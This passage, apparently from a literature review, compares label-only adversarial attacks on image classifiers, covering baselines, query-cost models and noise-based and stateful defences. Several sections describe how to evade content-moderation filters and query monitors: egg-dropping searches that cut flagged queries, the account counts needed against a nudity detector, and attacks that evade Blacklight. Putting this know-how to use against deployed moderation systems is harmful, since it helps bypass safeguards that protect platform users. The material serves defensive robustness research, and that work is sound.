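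At 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than HopSkipJump (46.60 against 44.53), so HopSkipJump's advantage over Boundary Attack doesn't by itself show that ARS-OPT beats Boundary Attack too. It probably does, because in the HopSkipJump paper Boundary Attack's median at 1,000 queries was almost four times HopSkipJump's, a much larger gap than the one between ARS-OPT and HopSkipJump.

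The HopSkipJump paper found that OPT's median Euclidean distortion was about six times HopSkipJump's in untargeted ImageNet attacks, at both 5,000 and 20,000 queries. OPT has had fewer independent tests than Boundary Attack, but Sign-OPT also performed much better than OPT in the 2019 results. Recent papers often include both Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump.

The indirect case for leaving out the old attacks is weaker when a team claims an advance in targeted attacks with a few thousand queries than when it works with larger budgets. At 5,000 queries in the HopSkipJump paper, Boundary Attack's median was 2.1 times HopSkipJump's and OPT's was 1.9 times. A change of model could cancel differences that small. At 20,000 queries, the ratios grew to 3.7 and 4.9.

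The baseline that links the old attack to the new one also has to suit the norm. In Chen and Gu's maximum-norm test on Inception-v3, OPT and HopSkipJump had nearly equal success rates, so a reader would learn almost nothing about how far a new attack was ahead of OPT from its win over HopSkipJump there, but a great deal from a win over RayS.

### A fixed reference or another strong rival

One old attack may still be worth keeping in every comparison. If two papers run the same attack on the same kind of model, readers can check whether their experiments are comparable. The odd Boundary Attack results in the Sign-OPT paper were noticed only because other teams had run Boundary Attack too. A fixed reference would also let readers follow progress over many years without multiplying many small gains, each measured under different conditions.

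Defence tests provide a second argument. Guo and colleagues measured the median Euclidean distortion after 30,000 queries with and without the PredCoin defence. Figures without the defence are in brackets.

| | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | SignFlip | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.00 (1.78) | 8.07 (1.34) | 4.12 (2.23) | 2.85 (1.51) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.67 (0.17) | 1.53 (0.11) | 2.42 (0.14) | 0.56 (0.10) |
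| GTSRB, German traffic signs | 3.74 (0.67) | 4.97 (0.49) | 5.59 (0.74) | 1.85 (0.46) |
| ImageNet | 11.30 (2.72) | 9.76 (1.13) | 38.60 (5.11) | 8.43 (1.02) |

Sign-OPT beat Boundary Attack on all four datasets when the defence was absent. With the defence in place, Boundary Attack did better on MNIST and GTSRB, and it was also ahead on CIFAR-10 by the 50,000-query mark. A team that had dropped Boundary Attack and run only Sign-OPT would have overestimated how well the defence worked on those three datasets.

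The likely reason is that PredCoin interferes less with Boundary Attack. Guo and colleagues trained its detector on probes like HopSkipJump's. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed 8.8% of Boundary Attack's adversarial queries but about 2.4% of those from each of the other three attacks. This supports testing defences against different kinds of attack. It is weaker support for including Boundary Attack in particular, because HopSkipJump did best on all four datasets and Boundary Attack's results never changed the overall assessment of the defence.

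The main objection to a fixed reference is the number of queries it requires. For their main ImageNet table, Xu and colleagues allowed each baseline up to 10,000 queries per image in untargeted attacks and, if it supported targeted attacks, 20,000 in those. With 1,000 images and two models, each baseline could use as many as 60 million queries. Adding Boundary Attack and OPT could have taken another 120 million.

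The same computing time could have gone to CISA, the strongest label-only attack in BlackboxBench. Neither the Prior-OPT paper nor the ARS-OPT paper includes it as a baseline, although it uses a surrogate, as Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT do. Omitting CISA is more serious than omitting Boundary Attack, because nobody can infer from the published results whether CISA would beat the attacks these papers propose. The ARS-OPT paper also uses its long list of baselines in only some of its experiments. On CLIP, Xu and colleagues compared their attacks only with Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT.

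Weak baselines can also make a defence look better than it is. On the five defended CIFAR-10 models in Chen and Gu's tests, Sign-OPT lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points, while RayS lowered it by 28 to 49. If the budget allows only one label-only attack on a defended model, it should be the stronger one.

Liu and colleagues followed this principle when they tested DPAttack on commercial image-labelling services. The services charge for each call, so Liu and colleagues ran only one baseline, ADBA, which they had found to be the strongest. That choice was reasonable, but the strongest baseline depends on the query budget. In their ImageNet test on ResNet-50, a version of Bounce succeeded on 9.5% of images with ten queries and ADBA on none. At 50 queries, ADBA led by 22.5% to 17.0%. On a CLIP model, Bounce led up to 100 queries, where it succeeded on 22.5% of images and ADBA on 20.5%.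 DPAttack needed a median of at most 23 queries on the commercial services at the stricter distortion limit, so Bounce would have been a useful second baseline.

Yuan and colleagues' results show the same problem with choosing a single strongest baseline. On CIFAR-10, RayS was the first baseline to reach a 20% success rate, after 1,329 queries, but Bounce was the first to reach 30%, after 2,133.

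HopSkipJump already meets most of the requirements for a fixed reference. It works in both norms, can run with or without a target class, and appears in every later paper in the first table. Its main weakness is untargeted maximum-norm attacks on ImageNet, where RayS is a better reference. Researchers who still want a direct comparison with Boundary Attack, from 2017, could run it on 100 images and one model. At 20,000 queries per image, that would take 2 million queries, a thirtieth of the number needed for a full set of results in Xu and colleagues' table. A sample that small would reveal a threefold gap but couldn't separate attacks with similar results.

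## When the number of queries is the wrong measure

Ranking attacks by total queries is fair only if every query has the same consequences for the attacker and returns a reliable label. Some targets don't meet one or both of these conditions. A social network that screens uploads for nudity may accept thousands of harmless pictures from an account but suspend it after a few rejected ones. Other services add random noise to each input or check for streams of similar images. An attack that looks obsolete by total queries might still do well against such targets.

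### Queries that a filter would flag

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the model assigns it to the class that the attacker wants to escape. They define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the price of any query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one. Only the model's output counts, so a photograph of a puppy that the filter wrongly rejects is flagged, and a successful adversarial example is not.

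The attacks were untargeted and ran against ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, with each image's correct class treated as the flagged one. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median distortion of 10 in the Euclidean norm or 8/255 in the maximum norm.

| Norm | Attack | Flagged queries | Total queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 54% |
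| | Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 2,873 | 53% |
| | Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 4,555 | 84% |
| | OPT | 4,975 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Maximum | RayS | 244 | 328 | 74% |
| | HopSkipJump | 1,789 | 3,591 | 50% |

In each norm, the attacks rank the same by flagged queries as by total queries, so no weighting of flagged against unflagged queries changes the order. Boundary Attack has the highest share of flagged queries because most of its trial moves fail, and a failed move returns the correct label, which is what gets a query flagged. As a result, OPT needs 2.1 times as many total queries as Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many flagged ones.

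Boundary Attack did unusually well here, reaching a median distortion of 10 in under 5,000 queries, whereas its median in the HopSkipJump paper was still 31.95 at 5,000. Tuning probably does not explain the difference, because Debenedetti and colleagues adjusted the search settings of OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump but left Boundary Attack at its defaults. Different starting images may be responsible.

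### Redesigning the search

The order does change when the attacks use a different search. Suppose 100 evenly spaced points lie on the line from a misclassified image to the original, and the model flags every point from number 64 onwards. A binary search tries points 50, 75, 62, 68, 65, 63 and 64, and four of those seven queries are flagged. Moving along the line one point at a time takes 64 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to move in tens until a query is flagged at point 70, then check one point at a time from 61. That takes 11 queries, two of them flagged.

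If an ordinary query costs 1, the cheapest search depends on the extra price of a flagged one:

| Search | Extra price 1 | Extra price 10 | Extra price 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 11 | 47 | 407 |
| Tens, then ones | 13 | 31 | 211 |
| One at a time | 65 | 74 | 164 |

Debenedetti and colleagues took this search from the egg-dropping puzzle, which asks for the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when only a few eggs may break. The search helps only when an attack measures distances. OPT uses 98% of its queries for this, Sign-OPT 23%, HopSkipJump 7% and Boundary Attack none. Each of the other queries tests a single point near the boundary, and about half of them are flagged if the boundary is nearly flat. OPT therefore gains the most from the search, and Boundary Attack can't easily use it.

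With the one-at-a-time search, OPT needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than unmodified HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT. But its unflagged queries rose 352-fold, to about 1.7 million per image. The modified OPT is therefore better than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query is more than about 6,300 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that it is between 1,000 and 10,000 times as bad, so either attack could be better. With the two-stage search, OPT made about 1,200 flagged and 22,000 unflagged queries, more of both than HopSkipJump.

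They also built a hybrid that puts OPT's slope measurements into HopSkipJump. It needed about 610 flagged and 1.1 million unflagged queries, fewer of each than the modified OPT. OPT's slope measurements were therefore useful under this cost model, but they worked better in HopSkipJump than in the complete 2018 algorithm.

Their theory gives OPT's estimator a much larger advantage, with fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT's by a factor of order d² for an image with d values. However, the proof sets the number of directions per step to T/d, where T is the number of steps. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is less than one direction unless the attack runs for at least 150,528 steps. The measured advantage is a better guide, with Sign-OPT needing about 2.2 times as many flagged queries as OPT.

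In the maximum norm, RayS still outperforms HopSkipJump. A version with the two-stage search, which also stops measuring once the distance has fallen by 10%, made 1.8 times fewer flagged queries than ordinary RayS and 8% fewer unflagged ones, so it is better whatever weight flagged queries are given. Debenedetti and colleagues also tested the one-at-a-time version on a commercial nudity detector with 200 images. It needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, while ordinary RayS needed 225, 172 of them flagged. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes to the images were large enough for a person to notice.

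### When unflagged queries also cost something

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, objected that the 2023 attacks give almost no weight to unflagged queries. The hybrid makes roughly a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On a platform that allows each account 2,400 posts a day and suspends it after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries would use up ten accounts. The million unflagged queries would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account at each daily limit.

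Their own method works however much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than an unflagged one. It replaces the midpoint of a binary search with a point closer to the misclassified end, and the worse a flagged query is, the closer that point is. It also moves HopSkipJump's random probes into the misclassified region, so that fewer are flagged, and gives the flagged ones more weight in the average.

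Salmani and colleagues applied these changes to SurFree, HopSkipJump, GeoDA and CGBA. On ResNet-50, all four beat the 2023 hybrid when a flagged query counted 10,000 or 100,000 times as much as an unflagged one, and also when only flagged queries counted. The modified HopSkipJump used one-query tests in place of OPT's slope measurements.

The tables leave out Boundary Attack and OPT. The indirect argument for omitting OPT is fairly strong, because the hybrid had already beaten the modified OPT on the same kind of model and images. The argument is weaker for Boundary Attack, which nobody had adapted to a setting where some queries count more than others.

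Unmodified attacks also changed order in the same experiments when flagged queries counted for more, but this probably has more to do with the smaller number of queries than with the weighting. On one ImageNet model, with each flagged query counted as two and a total budget of 10,000, HopSkipJump had a lower median distortion (2.24) than GeoDA (2.80) or SurFree (4.09). With each flagged query counted as 1,000 and a budget of 250,000, HopSkipJump was the worst of the four attacks, at 23.72 against 10.80 for GeoDA and 17.49 for SurFree. If half the queries are flagged, the first budget allows about 6,700 queries and the second only 500. HopSkipJump also trails GeoDA and SurFree at 500 queries when all queries count equally.

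### Noisy targets

Random errors in the labels affect the two main parts of a label-only attack differently. Suppose each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. An average over many probes still points in the right direction, but its signal shrinks to 1 − 2p times its original size, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many probes for the same accuracy. This is about 1.2 times as many when p is 5% and four times as many when p is 25%.

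Binary search is much more fragile, because one wrong label makes it discard the half that contains the boundary. HopSkipJump's search on a 224 by 224 colour image uses 26 labels, and if each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only 26%.

In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) found that changing 5% of the labels at random on MNIST nearly quadrupled HopSkipJump's median distortion. They replaced its binary search with a procedure that estimates the position of the boundary and the amount of noise, and used these estimates to decide how many probes to send. The modified attack kept the distortion at its noise-free level and used about 35% more queries than HopSkipJump. A simpler remedy, sending each query three times and taking the majority label, used more than twice as many queries as the modified attack and gave slightly higher distortion.

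Real defences usually add noise to the image, which changes labels mainly near the boundary. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added Gaussian noise to every input, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 changed the labels of about 0.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but of 13% to 31% of the queries that four label-only attacks sent. These are the attacks' success rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a Euclidean limit of 1:

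| Noise | Queries | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 36.2% | 59.1% | 86.4% | 64.7% |
| | 10,000 | 84.6% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 33.0% | 20.6% | 48.1% | 11.7% |
| | 10,000 | 61.3% | 23.4% | 81.9% | 12.2% |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 14.0% | 21.7% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| | 10,000 | 20.0% | 22.8% | 22.7% | 12.4% |

With the weaker noise, Boundary Attack moved well ahead of Sign-OPT and GeoDA, probably because it makes larger moves. At a distance of 1 from the original, its default inward step is 0.01, while noise of 0.001 typically shifts the image by only 0.001 in any one direction, so the label mostly reflects the step. Sign-OPT and GeoDA depend on much smaller changes, which the noise can hide. This doesn't explain HopSkipJump's good result, because its published settings also use tiny probes. Byun and colleagues may have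 used larger ones.

On ImageNet, the weaker noise cut HopSkipJump's success rate at 20,000 queries from 99.6% to 32.4% and Sign-OPT's from 88.0% to 8.0%. Sign-OPT's mean distortion rose with more queries, from 35 after 5,000 to 88 after 20,000. Byun and colleagues didn't run Boundary Attack on ImageNet.

They didn't test OPT, but it should be especially vulnerable because its slope estimates greatly magnify small errors in distance. It also did badly against random noise in BlackboxBench.

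Boundary Attack's win over Sign-OPT agrees with the PredCoin results on small images. These results are good evidence against testing a randomised defence with Sign-OPT alone. HopSkipJump beat Boundary Attack in all 12 of Byun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparisons, which covered four noise-based defences at three budgets, so the case for keeping Boundary Attack is weak.

An attacker who knows about the noise can also adapt. Byun and colleagues had HopSkipJump repeat each query and take the most common label. With 10,000 queries and noise of 0.01, five repetitions lowered the attack's success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%, because fewer queries were left for the search. With 200,000 queries, 20 repetitions raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%. The results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an attack can use extra queries more selectively than by repeating every query. They concluded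 that the randomised defences they tested added almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

An attacker could also adapt to the defender's noise by using larger probes. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) analysed score-based attacks and found that the ratio α of the noise to the probe size largely determines how much the noise hinders the attack. The paper's upper bound on the number of queries grows with (α + 0.71)², so it is about six times the noise-free bound when the noise and the probe are the same size, and 65 times when the noise is five times as large. But a larger probe gives a cruder gradient estimate. In the paper's experiments, making the probes of the score-based attack NES five times as large raised its failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

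Noise in the scores alone wouldn't affect a label-only attack. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested AAA, a defence that misleads score-based attacks without changing the predicted label. AAA did little against two label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, but randomising the input or the network's internal features helped. The label-only attack RayS was more effective than the score-based attacks even with defences in place, so a label-only attack can be the stronger test when a defence manipulates scores.

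### Targets that monitor sequences of queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to detect an attack while it is running. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a typical system, which converts each image into a set of features and compares them with those of stored queries. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service can reject the query or ban the account.

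Monitoring for similar queries catches label-only attacks because they send many nearly identical images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) traces most of the similar queries to estimating gradients and locating the boundary, the two stages that made HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT efficient. The one-at-a-time searches that avoid flagged queries should be even easier to detect, since they send hundreds or thousands of similar images along one line. Debenedetti and colleagues left such monitoring out of their measure of attack efficiency.

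According to *Blacklight* (2020), the first detector worked only on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and reset itself after each detection. The paper introduced a faster system, Blacklight, that compares short fingerprints of the images. It reduced the success rates of some strong attacks to 0%. Attackers have since found ways to evade such monitoring, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of DPAttack's activity.

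Monitoring can also produce false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose successive frames are naturally similar. It describes an alternative that counts how often an account's queries produce almost equal scores for the model's two most likely labels. That signal should apply to any attack that stays near the decision boundary, including Boundary Attack and OPT.

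These studies show that an attack's total query count can be a poor guide to whether a service will stop it. But none of them compares Boundary Attack or OPT with newer label-only attacks under monitoring, so they give no reason to bring either attack back as a standard baseline.

### Checking whether a defence hides its gradients

Label-only attacks are also useful to researchers who have full access to a model. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the model much harder to fool, a problem called gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues cite defensive distillation, which cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. When other researchers applied the same attacks to the values the network computes just before its output probabilities, the rate returned to almost 100%.

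*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends attacks that don't use gradients, including label-only ones, mainly to test for gradient masking. An attack with access to the gradient should almost always do better than one without it, both on average and on individual images. If it does worse, that is strong evidence of masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes the same comparison in a list of checks, along with a check that an attack with no limit on distortion always succeeds.

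The guidance specifies only a kind of attack, and researchers have often chosen Boundary Attack. *REGroup* (2020), for instance, used it with two other gradient-free attacks to argue that a new defence did not mask its gradients. But this check can be worthless if the gradient-free attack is weak, because a gradient attack will outperform it even if masking has weakened the gradient attack too.

In Chen and Gu's RayS experiments, for example, a researcher who compared only HopSkipJump with the better gradient attack would have seen no sign of masking on any of the five defended models, but RayS beat both gradient attacks on three of them. The newer RayS was therefore more useful than HopSkipJump for this maximum-norm test, and Boundary Attack would have been a poor choice.

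Even when the label-only attack clearly beats the gradient attack, the result doesn't show why. On one of the three models, changing the loss function made the gradient attack much stronger. Chen and Gu saw a similar difference between two score-based attacks, which suggests that the usual loss was part of the reason the gradient attack lost. Researchers should therefore improve the gradient attack as well as report the label-only result.

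The 2019 guide also warns that some defences can make gradient-free attacks fail. Input noise, for example, disrupts binary search and small probes. An attack designed for noisy labels tests a randomised defence better than any of the standard attacks do. If the defence is deterministic, RayS can replace Boundary Attack in the maximum norm, and HopSkipJump can replace it in the Euclidean norm.

### What the attack libraries offer

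Convenience may help explain why old baselines persist. An earlier version of Foolbox's documentation lists Boundary Attack first among its decision-based attacks. Foolbox now also offers simpler attacks that need only labels, such as blending an image with random noise until the model misclassifies it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another open-source library, includes Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, GeoDA and a black-box version of GRAPHITE.

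Debenedetti and colleagues took Boundary Attack from Foolbox but got OPT from the OPT developers' code repository, which also contains Sign-OPT. Anyone who downloads Sign-OPT as a baseline therefore gets OPT too, which may have made OPT easy to include long after better attacks existed.

This can only be part of the explanation. HopSkipJump is as easy to get as Boundary Attack, and the code for RayS is public too. When authors explain their choice of baselines, they usually mention performance or the attacker's access, not convenience.

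The ready-made Boundary Attack in the older Foolbox version runs for 5,000 iterations by default and can try up to 25 directions in each. A full run could therefore use far more than the 1,000 to 10,000 queries that many recent papers allow.
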